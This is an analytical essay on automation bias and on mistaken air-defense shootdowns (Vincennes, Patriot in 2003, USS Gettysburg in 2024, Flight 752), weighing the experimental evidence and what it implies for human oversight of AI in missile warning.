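People often accept a wrong alarm because they do not look at the evidence against it, even when that evidence is on their screen. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it since the 1990s, mostly with airline pilots and students in flight simulators. Their experiments show that it is common and hard to train away. The experiments are weaker evidence about soldiers, partly because it is often sensible to follow a machine that is usually right.

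### A fire that only the computer reported

The idea of automation bias grew out of a simulated engine emergency that Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave to pilots in *Electronic Checklists* (1992). The checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although the instruments contradicted this advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 percent of the pilots using an automated checklist followed the advice, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional one. Doing so left the aircraft relying on its burning engine.

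Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later ran a broader test on pilots of computerised airliners. They divided the mistakes caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gives no warning. In an error of commission, or wrong acceptance, a person follows a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence.

Aviation Today (2000), a trade publication, describes such trials on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could reveal an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely reported a fire in flight, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

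That result is less damning than it sounds, because a 747 can fly on three of its four engines. Shutting down a healthy engine does little harm, while ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft. If ignoring a fire is 100 times worse than shutting down a healthy engine, shutting the engine down is right whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 1 percent. The pilots' recollections are more troubling. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions afterward were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. These pilots believed they had confirmed the alarm, so they had not knowingly acted on an unconfirmed one. The Vincennes crew's memories of a diving aircraft, which Fogarty attributed to scenario fulfillment, may have formed in a similar way.

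### What people miss when a machine is watching

People who watch for rare events tend to detect fewer of them over time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Automation gives operators more of this kind of monitoring to do, as it did for the Patriot crews.

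Fatigue is only part of the explanation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that separated the effects of fatigue from those of relying on a machine to keep watch. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons at 100 events, when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

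Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups had watched the same screen for the same time, so tiredness cannot explain the difference. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

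Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it got 88.67 of the 100 events right, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid would have got 88 if its instructions had been carried out automatically. On average, the students corrected 5.64 of its 12 failures but got wrong 4.97 of the 88 events it had handled correctly, so the students and the aid together did about as well as the aid alone. A human veto would add little if all mistakes counted equally, as they did in this experiment, but it could be worth having on a weapon if the few mistakes the operator catches are the ones that kill friendly pilots.

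Skitka then asked whether people look at the other evidence and dismiss it, or never look. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine was failing, and told them how reliable each source was. The students mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Neither did another 69 students given a similar problem about a car. She concluded that commission errors come from failing to check. The conclusion is plausible, but her scenarios showed the students both readings and gave them nothing else to do. An operator has to spend time finding the second reading and often doesn't know how reliable either source is.

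### Do two people catch more than one?

Armed forces rely heavily on a second person to guard against accepting a wrong alarm. Skitka tested this remedy with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other work.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events or follow wrong instructions. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people each miss 31 percent of events independently, and either can speak up, the pair should miss only about 10 percent. The students' lapses were evidently not independent, presumably because both partners were waiting for the same prompts.

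Another likely cause is that people try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals at spotting brief flashes on a screen. In a parallel NASA simulation, crews of professional pilots still made errors with automation, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

The students had no training in dividing up the checks, and the copilots had arithmetic to do, so the result may not apply to all crews. But it suggests that a second person reading the same prompt adds little. Arkhipov and his captain had different evidence, while the Patriot posts near Karbala all had the same kind. A crew might do better if one member ignored the aid and watched only the other evidence, but Skitka did not test this arrangement.

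### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Frequent false alarms make people less likely to act on an alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an experiment in which student pilots did a tracking task, similar to controlling an aircraft, while an alert warned them of possible collisions with other traffic. As the alert produced more false warnings, the pilots complied with it less, and their tracking improved, probably because they had stopped attending to a warning that was seldom useful.

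Complying less often can be the right policy when most alerts are false. The danger is that people start dismissing all such alerts, including true ones, without checking them. The sailor on the Stark did this when he switched off an alarm that sounded too easily.

Making an alarm very accurate does not solve this problem. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An alarm that is right 99 times in 100 does much less harm in total than one that is right half the time, but its crew gets almost no practice at recognising a false alarm and has good reason to expect that any given alarm is real.

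### Aircraft identification, and advice labeled "AI"

The experiments closest to air defense asked people to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the shape of their wings and tails, then had seven or ten seconds to classify each partly hidden aircraft. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, so the experiment tested how people react to the label "AI", not how they use a real system.

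The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 percent among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as the overconfidence of beginners. But the figures include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not show how often people accepted bad advice. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, so switching to the advice of a supposedly well-tested algorithm was hardly irrational.

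In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of those trials.

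Those percentages need care, because their denominator appears to include every easier trial with AI advice, right or wrong. (The 702 civilians had five such rounds each and received AI advice in about 45 percent of them, which makes roughly 1,580 trials, and the analysis covers 1,592.) Two things follow:

- The rate of wrong acceptance is too low. Considering only the trials in which the advice was wrong, a regression in the same paper puts it at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.
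- The rate of rejecting correct advice is probably too high. It seems to include people who kept a right answer because the AI had agreed with it.

By either calculation, cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. Their training may be the reason, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

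More encouragingly, the cadets took the adviser's testing into account. They switched nearly twice as often when told that it had been tested extensively as when told that it was still in testing. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

Professionals can also err by trusting AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The second mistake makes agreement between doctor and AI seem more conclusive than it is. Yet in a 2023 study of mammograms cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience. Making people "more skeptical" would therefore reduce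 their reliance on bad advice but also lead them to discount more good advice.

All these advisers gave answers without reasons. A current chatbot can also argue fluently for its recommendation, which might help a reviewer find a flaw or might make the recommendation more persuasive. These experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

### What reduced wrong acceptance?

| Remedy | Who took part | Result |
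|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | 144 students | No fewer errors |
| An instruction that they must verify every prompt | The same students | No significant effect |
| The word "Verify" beside every prompt | The same students | No significant effect |
| Teaching people about automation bias | The same students | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of six; missed events did not fall |
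| Making pilots accountable for their performance | Airline pilots | No significant effect |
| Pilots' own sense of accountability | The same pilots | More double-checking and fewer errors, but only as a correlation |
| Military and AI education | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Wrong acceptance less than half as common; cause uncertain |

Teaching students about automation bias was the only deliberate intervention here that clearly worked, and those students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. A general reminder to verify probably fails because it gives people no reason to doubt the current prompt more than the previous one, which was right. Teaching also did not reduce omissions, perhaps because nothing reminds students of the lesson when the machine gives no prompt.

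Pilots who felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more, but they may simply have been more careful people. Accountability imposed by the researchers did not significantly change performance. Commanders cannot order a crew to feel responsible, so the finding is hard to apply through measures such as inspections or penalties.

Experience did not reliably prevent errors either. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to errors of omission.

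*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best prompted people to think critically about the output and verify it independently.

These experiments leave two popular remedies largely untested: giving people more time, and making them commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn found more switching in harder rounds, but those rounds could combine a shorter deadline with a hidden feature of the aircraft, and relying on advice is more reasonable when people have less information. Everyone in the aircraft experiments committed to a judgment first, so there was no comparison group. This would also be difficult for a Patriot crew to do, because the computer's label arrives with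 the track.

### Is "automation bias" a fair name?

Critics of the term "automation bias" have a good case, because calling an error a bias suggests a defect in the operator, when the fault may lie with whoever designed the display, set the deadline or described the machine as reliable. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that interface design contributes to the problem even among highly trained pilots. The European Union's law on AI requires companies that provide high-risk systems to make it possible for operators to be aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this approach does not deal adequately with design and context as causes. Skitka's results partly support that argument, since awareness reduced one kind of error but not the other.

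Jovchevski and colleagues defend the term "automation bias" by limiting it to cases in which the operator had a reasonable workload and could reach the contrary evidence. They call the bias weak when the operator never consults that evidence, and associate this with negligence. They call it strong when the operator knows of the evidence but follows the machine anyway, and associate this with giving the machine unwarranted authority.

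These distinctions help, but they make the term hard to apply outside a laboratory. Skitka's students had perfectly reliable gauges on the same screen, so anyone who followed a wrong prompt had ignored better evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the aircraft's speed but little time to think about it. Whether the speed counts as accessible evidence depends on what the screen showed and what the crew had been trained to notice. Calling the crew negligent would require knowing both.

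*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes the underlying difficulty as a Catch-22. Designers automate a task because they think the machine does it better than people, but then rely on a person to recognise and overrule the machine's errors.

The word "automation" can mislead too. In the comparison of cadets and civilians, both groups switched as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI, to within a percentage point. Much of what the term describes may be ordinary deference to a competent-sounding adviser. The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes deferred to his colleagues while ignoring his console. Instead of relying on the label, an accident inquiry would do better to list the contrary evidence the operator could have reached, how long it would have taken to check, and what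 the operator had been told about the machine's errors.

### How far do simulators resemble a crew under fire?

The students risked nothing worse than a poor score, and many took part for course credit. A battery crew that believes a missile is coming at it has a strong reason to fire that none of these experiments reproduced. Fear could make the crew check less. Waiting is also more dangerous for the crew than it was for the students, so some of the crew's extra readiness to fire would be justified. An experiment on gauges cannot separate that justified readiness from the effect of fear.

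The airline pilots are a closer match to the Patriot crews of 2003. The pilots were professionals using familiar equipment, and their mistakes show that expertise alone does not stop people from accepting a wrong alarm. But pilots train repeatedly for engine fires, have instruments that can confirm a fire, and usually control the aircraft themselves. The Patriot crews had practised rote drills and had little besides the radar to consult. These differences suggest the crews would have found it harder than the pilots to catch a false alarm.

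The experiments also differ from real warning work in how often the automation errs. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in 100 events, and the aircraft advice was wrong about half the time. A warning officer may serve for years without seeing the particular failure that matters, and Lyell and Coiera's finding implies that such a record would make the officer more trusting than the students were. Repeated false alarms would make the officer less trusting. A real crew may therefore accept wrong alarms more or less often than laboratory rates such as 8 or 18 percent, depending on its experience with its own alarms.

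## Did later reforms prevent mistaken shootdowns?

Reforms after 1988 and 2003 probably made some mistakes harder to repeat, but mistaken shootdowns continued. On 22 December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser with a later version of the Vincennes's Aegis system, shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The reforms had mostly given crews clearer information or an extra chance to refuse to fire, but that night some of the information was wrong and no one refused.

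### Displays and team training after the Vincennes

The Navy responded to the Vincennes shootdown with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which ran through most of the 1990s. Psychologists and naval officers studied how people in a combat information center work out what is happening around their ship, and designed displays and training to help them.

A prototype display plotted an aircraft's altitude over time, so that an operator could see a climb without comparing two readings. It also showed the evidence for and against an aircraft being hostile, which might have helped a crew that was interpreting every report as a sign of the attack it expected. The training taught teams to share information without being asked, to correct each other, and to review their own mistakes after exercises. Results in simulators were encouraging, but those crews knew they were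 in no danger.

The research cost little compared with a cruiser. Putting its results on ships costs more, because a new display requires new software and the crew has to relearn its consoles. A better display also helps only when its data are correct, as they were on the Vincennes. Team training takes days at sea with other ships and aircraft, and the Navy has to set aside those days again for each new crew.

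### Permission, consent and expertise after Patriot

The quickest change after the Patriot shootdowns came during the war, when the Air Force ordered batteries not to engage anything without its approval. This left the coalition without most of its missile defense.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory then spent five years on slower remedies, which he describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Some units had routinely left their launchers on standby to get a second look, although that arrangement had contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. The Army replaced it with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. An order to ready the launchers should therefore no longer start an engagement by accident. However, the setting adds a step during a missile attack, and an operator who believes a false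 alarm will still consent to the engagement.

Training changed less. The team built a demonstration course in which operators practised difficult judgments under expert instructors instead of memorising drills. The course went well, and units can now buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. This is Hawley's account of how his own ideas were received. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, had no stake in those ideas, but he also concluded after a Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

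Personnel rules also hindered reform. According to Hawley, operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, and the Army kept reassigning them before then.

| Reform | Mistake it could catch | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displays that show altitude over time | Misreading a climb as a descent | New software and retraining; no help if the data are wrong |
| Team training in speaking up | A colleague's error | Days at sea, repeated for every crew |
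| Air Force approval for each Patriot shot | A battery acting alone on a false track | Most of the missile defense |
| Weapon Safe | A launch that nobody meant to order | An extra step under missile attack |
| Expert training for Patriot crews | Unthinking trust in the computer's label | Years in one job, which the Army rarely allowed |

Costs help explain which reforms lasted. The Army could install Weapon Safe once, but it had to keep paying for skilled crews, and training budgets are easy to cut when nothing has gone wrong.

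### Two jets that looked like missiles

The cruiser Gettysburg was the air-defense command ship for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, whose aircraft had just made their first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an American official saying that the carrier's group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time.

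The crew then mistook two F/A-18s returning to land on the carrier for more cruise missiles and fired an SM-2 missile at each. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the first jet's crew assumed the missile was aimed at a Houthi weapon until it turned toward them. They ejected before it hit. The second jet's pilot lit his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him. All four airmen survived. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

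The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Several things had gone wrong at about the same time:

- Gettysburg's IFF equipment was malfunctioning, so the jets appeared as unknown contacts.
- Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening.
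- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
- The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.
- The watch in the combat information center was changing over, and the incoming sailors did not know that the IFF had failed.

The planning had also gone badly. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes, and that its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. Air Force Times adds that people aboard believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The captain knew that the plan for the friendly aircraft had changed, since he had telephoned his superiors that night, surprised that they had reassigned strike jets to air defense.

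The cruiser and the carrier group had spent only seven of the previous 45 days together. The reform depended on time at sea, but a shortage of refueling ships had cut their joint training before deployment from ten days to two.

### What a missing IFF reply was worth

Gettysburg's crew, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, treated an aircraft's failure to identify itself as a sign that it was a missile. Investigators wrote that "expectation and false belief" about the IFF and Link 16 contributed to the error. This fits the definition of automation bias, because the watch relied on the absence of a signal from a machine.

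A hypothetical example shows how much the fault mattered. Suppose ten friendly aircraft approach for every cruise missile, and a missile never returns a friendly reply. If the IFF is working and misses one friendly aircraft in 100, a contact that doesn't reply is about 91 percent likely to be a missile. If the IFF misses half of them, the probability falls to about 17 percent. The screen would look the same in both cases, so the watch needed to know how well the IFF was working to interpret it. Several watchstanders told investigators that the IFF failed often, so even without a report that it was down that night, they had reason to give a missing reply less weight.

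A 17 percent chance of a missile might still justify firing if there were no time to learn more. Each jet carried two airmen, while a cruise missile could have killed many more sailors. The case against the captain therefore depends heavily on whether the crew had time for a quick check, such as asking the carrier which of its aircraft were still in the air.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes investigators' finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The public accounts do not give the number of minutes, so outsiders cannot check the claim about time as they can for the Vincennes. The finding also describes the group as a whole, in which the sailors who saw unknown contacts did not know the IFF was down, while people on the carrier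 were expecting the jets to land.

Faulty equipment clearly contributed to the shootdown, since the investigators' conclusion, as TWZ quotes it, refers to the "deficient condition" of the IFF and Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, but its own account includes the failed IFF.

### People who could have stopped the shots

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Aegis fired by itself. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had little awareness of what was happening around the ship and that his team could not help him regain it.

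The admiral and his staff on the carrier were more like humans on the loop, because the cruiser would fire unless one of them stopped it. At 11:25 p.m. GMT the strike group's lawyer noticed that a supposed enemy missile was showing as friendly. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on the group's staff who could have ordered a halt, did not do so for almost five minutes. Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have saved even the second jet. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have prevented the second shot. The rest of the delay harmed nobody only because the cruiser did not fire at the third aircraft.

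The investigators blamed a lack of "forceful backup", joint training and cohesion in the group (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Forceful backup is the Navy's term for challenging a colleague, including a senior one, until he responds. Developing that habit was a main purpose of the training that followed the Vincennes shootdown. The watchstanders had practised it and the Navy had certified them in it, but they did not do it under attack.

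The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jets appeared as unknown despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly. An officer on the Vincennes had also suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody followed up. The Vincennes had correct altitude data throughout, whereas Gettysburg's own IFF picture was faulty. Showing the existing data more clearly, as the Navy's researchers had tried to do in the 1990s, would therefore have helped less on Gettysburg.

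### Can anyone measure whether the reforms worked?

American warships spent few of the 36 years between the two cruisers' shootdowns under sustained air attack. The long gap therefore mostly reflects how rarely the ships were tested, and is weak evidence that the reforms worked.

The Red Sea campaign is a better test. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships or aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart that Air Force Times describes. If the Navy fired at one real target in each attack, Gettysburg's two mistakes would be about 1 percent of engagements, compared with 18 percent for Patriot in 2003. The 1 percent figure is very rough, because some attacks involved several weapons and others may have drawn no fire.

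Even an accurate figure for the share of mistakes would not prove that the reforms helped, because that share also depends on how common real threats are. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly flights near each ship and how often crews nearly fired on them. It would also need to count near misses, which official statements can leave out. Central Command's first announcement about Gettysburg, for example, did not mention the second jet.

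### When permission never came

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defense crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected retaliation but had not closed its airspace to airliners.

Iran's official investigation attributed the mistake partly to the battery's misaligned radar. The crew had not realigned it with north after moving the battery, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator mistook it for a cruise missile and tried to report it, but his message did not reach his command. He fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft and again about thirty seconds later.

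By the same account, Iranian procedure did not allow him to fire without permission, which was essentially the rule the Air Force had imposed on Patriot in 2003. Under such a rule, nobody should fire when communications fail. But the rule was only an instruction, and the battery could still launch without permission. The operator, frightened and unable to reach anyone, decided that he could not wait.

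Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, regarded Iran's explanation as incomplete, although a Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. If the official account is broadly right, a rule requiring remote approval is only as reliable as its communications, unless the weapon cannot fire without a code or signal from higher command. Such a lock would have protected Flight 752, but it would also have left the battery unable to fire at a real missile whenever the line failed. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado also had a poor connection to headquarters, and its rules allowed it to fire in self-defense.

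The case tests one of the ideas behind the American reforms, but not how well they were carried out, because Iran was not bound by them.

The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 may have little to do with automation. Press reports blame a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, who could have misidentified the jets by eye, on his radar, or because of wrong directions from the ground. Until an official finding establishes which of these happened, the case can't count for or against any of the reforms here. If he mistook the aircraft in front of him, a new consent step in a missile battery would not have prevented the shootdowns.

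### Was the fault in the software contract?

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that inquiries overlook causes that arise years before a shootdown. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to the way the Pentagon bought the weapons systems' software. Under this approach, called the waterfall model, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and its users try it only near the end, when major changes cost too much.

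His best evidence on Aegis comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor, who had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. Jaffe recalls shouting at his boss in the mid-1970s that the display needed to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but he lost the argument. The Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came for one meeting of a few hours, which he thought was inadequate for designing a display for people in combat. More than a decade later, the Vincennes crew misread a climb as a descent. The official investigation recommended better altitude displays, but its 153-page report never mentions RCA.

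Jaffe was speaking long after the event, and hindsight may have sharpened his account. Ding also cites a government audit that came out three weeks after the shootdown but relied on interviews conducted before it. The audit criticised the Navy's tests of Aegis as unrealistic, partly because crews could work out roughly where and when each test target would appear.

Ding quotes Hawley's complaint about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army issued it anyway because it had already spent the money. In a more serious case that Ding describes, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in 1991 failed to intercept a Scud because its computer's timing had drifted during long continuous operation. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because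 they assumed no crew would run the computer that long without restarting it. A human veto could not have helped, because the system never proposed firing.

Ding writes that after 2003 the Army improved Patriot's software and displays but did not change the purchasing process. On this view, each reform fixes the problems behind the previous accident, while the same purchasing process creates the conditions for the next one.

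The Gettysburg shootdown happened after Ding's article appeared, so it is a modest test of his theory. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault had affected ships "across the board", and the Navy said it had since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis. The Navy valued another F/A-18F lost on the same deployment at $60 million, so correcting the defects earlier would probably have been worth the cost even if it had saved only the jet that was shot down.

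The Navy's investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they found failings up and down the chain of command, including too much reliance on the ship's technology. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the campaign, and many evidently had the same software fault, yet the Navy has not reported that any of the others shot down a friendly jet. This supports the investigators' view, because the fault alone cannot explain why this ship fired.

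Ding could reply that such accidents need several failures at once, so a fault on 30 ships may cause only one shootdown. He could also cite Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, who wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of practice. Wikoff's admission puts part of the responsibility above the captain, though still with commanders and not contractors.

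Both explanations seem right about Gettysburg, because fixing either problem would probably have been enough. Working IFF would have marked the jets as friendly. A watch team that knew the IFF was down, or a staff officer who spoke up, would probably have prevented at least one of the shots. A software correction protects every ship that receives it, but only from that fault. A crew that questions its equipment may also catch faults nobody has found yet, if it has enough training days.

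Ding's argument is weaker as a general theory. Contractors used the waterfall method to develop the software in all three of his accidents, but they also used it for much military software that caused no accident, and he does not compare the rates. He contrasts the accidents with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when an Air Force software team that worked closely with its users repaired a failing flight-planning tool within 12 hours. He admits that this was a single mission and that a mishap there would have had different consequences. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so it could not have waited for a repair as users of a planning tool can.

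Ding also compares his theory with two older ones. Normal accidents theory holds that complicated systems with little slack will sometimes fail whatever their operators do. High reliability theory holds that organisations can prevent most accidents through experience and a culture of learning from mistakes. Ding accepts that the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 fits normal accidents theory fairly well. He attributes the false track to several Patriot radars following the same aircraft, an interaction that would have been hard for designers to foresee and that closer contact with users might not have exposed before the war.

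His remedy of continual software revision also depends on crews telling developers what is broken, but according to TWZ, nobody had properly passed reports of Gettysburg's failing systems up the chain of command. A Navy officer praised contractors for learning to correct Aegis software rapidly over the two years before December 2025. The shootdown happened about halfway through that period, and the watch team did not know there was a fault to report.

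## What do these cases imply for AI in missile warning and air defense?

The cases best support the lesson that keeping a person in charge of an AI system offers real protection only if that person has time to think and some evidence that did not come through the AI. Other people have concluded that human common sense can be trusted, that a rushed veto is a formality, or that it would be better to improve the automation. The rules in force in late 2026 mostly require a person's involvement without specifying what the person must know or how long they must have to decide.

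### Petrov's common sense

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, argues that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do, without understanding the consequences. Petrov could ask whether an American attack with five missiles made sense, while the software only compared bright spots with the known features of a rocket flare.

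The argument is strongest for faults that nobody foresaw. Engineers can write a safeguard against a known fault, but Oko's designers do not seem to have expected clouds to reflect sunlight the way they did near the equinox. Every copy of a program also makes the same mistake in the same conditions, so a flaw in Patriot's software endangers aircraft near every battery, whereas a reckless crew endangers only those near its own.

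Petrov's case supports this view less than it seems to, because his best reason was simple enough to program. Engineers could have written a rule not to treat fewer than, say, fifty launches as an attack until radar confirmed them. In Podvig's reconstruction, Soviet procedure already had a stricter rule of waiting for nuclear explosions, and a machine that followed it would not have launched that night. People's ability to make sense of a situation can also mislead them. The Vincennes crew interpreted an aircraft that was climbing steadily and not answering the radio as an attacking F-14.

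Scharre's contrast fits older software better than current AI. A large language model can readily produce the argument that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, partly because Petrov's story appears so often in its training text. The 1983 alarm is therefore a poor test of a model's judgment, since the model may only be repeating that text. A fault that nobody has written about would be a better test.

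### A veto with no time to use it

A Brookings article applying the Patriot cases to AI quotes Hawley's view that humans are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervising a machine. Ben Green of the University of Michigan reached a similar conclusion about civilian government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and judged that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate.

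On this view, requiring a human can be worse than having no such rule. Officials who believe that an operator will catch mistakes have less reason to pay for better software, and the operator takes the blame for mistakes that get through. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director, who had at most ten seconds to abort.

The argument holds when operators have ten seconds to decide, but it is weak when they have ten minutes. American officers had several minutes during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and they used them to check other sensors. Requiring operators to authorise each shot also helps somewhat even if they rarely think hard, because the system then doesn't fire when the crew is distracted or a phone line is dead.

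According to Brookings, the US Army's air-defense manual now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose the mode and typically use automatic. This division is sensible when the software identifies targets correctly. But Patriot's software labelled the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and an aircraft given the same wrong label today could still be engaged in automatic mode.

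### Software that contradicts the crew

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could avoid some human errors in battle. One of his examples was the scenario fulfillment that investigators blamed for the Vincennes shootdown. He also argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.

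The Vincennes shootdown best supports this view. Aegis had the airliner's altitude throughout, and a few lines of code could have compared successive readings and announced a climb. Software could also have checked the airline timetable in the right time zone, which the identification supervisor, working in a dark room, apparently failed to do. A program could have compared the Tornado's speed with that of the missile it was mistaken for.

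It is much less clear that a fully automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner. The aircraft was flying toward the ship and did not answer, and a standing order told crews to assume it was hostile. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited. A machine with the same order and permission might have fired sooner. The case therefore supports software that checks a crew's claims more than software that decides for them. The Patriot cases support the same conclusion, because there the software produced the false label.

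An automated check that can only delay or block a shot would fit this evidence, though it would sometimes block a shot at a real missile. An army could tolerate such errors more easily against slow aircraft than against a warhead arriving within a minute.

Replacing hand-written criteria with machine learning might reduce errors, but it would make the remaining ones harder to find. The British investigators could see that Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. A neural network has no written criteria to inspect, and its accuracy depends on the examples it was trained on. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, whom Brookings quotes, expects real battlefields to vary more than any training data.

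### More sensors and more time

The remaining position is that safety depends on the arrangement around the operator. If a second kind of sensor must support any warning, and nobody has to act within minutes, the system doesn't need an unusually wise officer or an unusually good algorithm. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support this position well, because ordinary officers rejected them after checking other sensors, which showed nothing.

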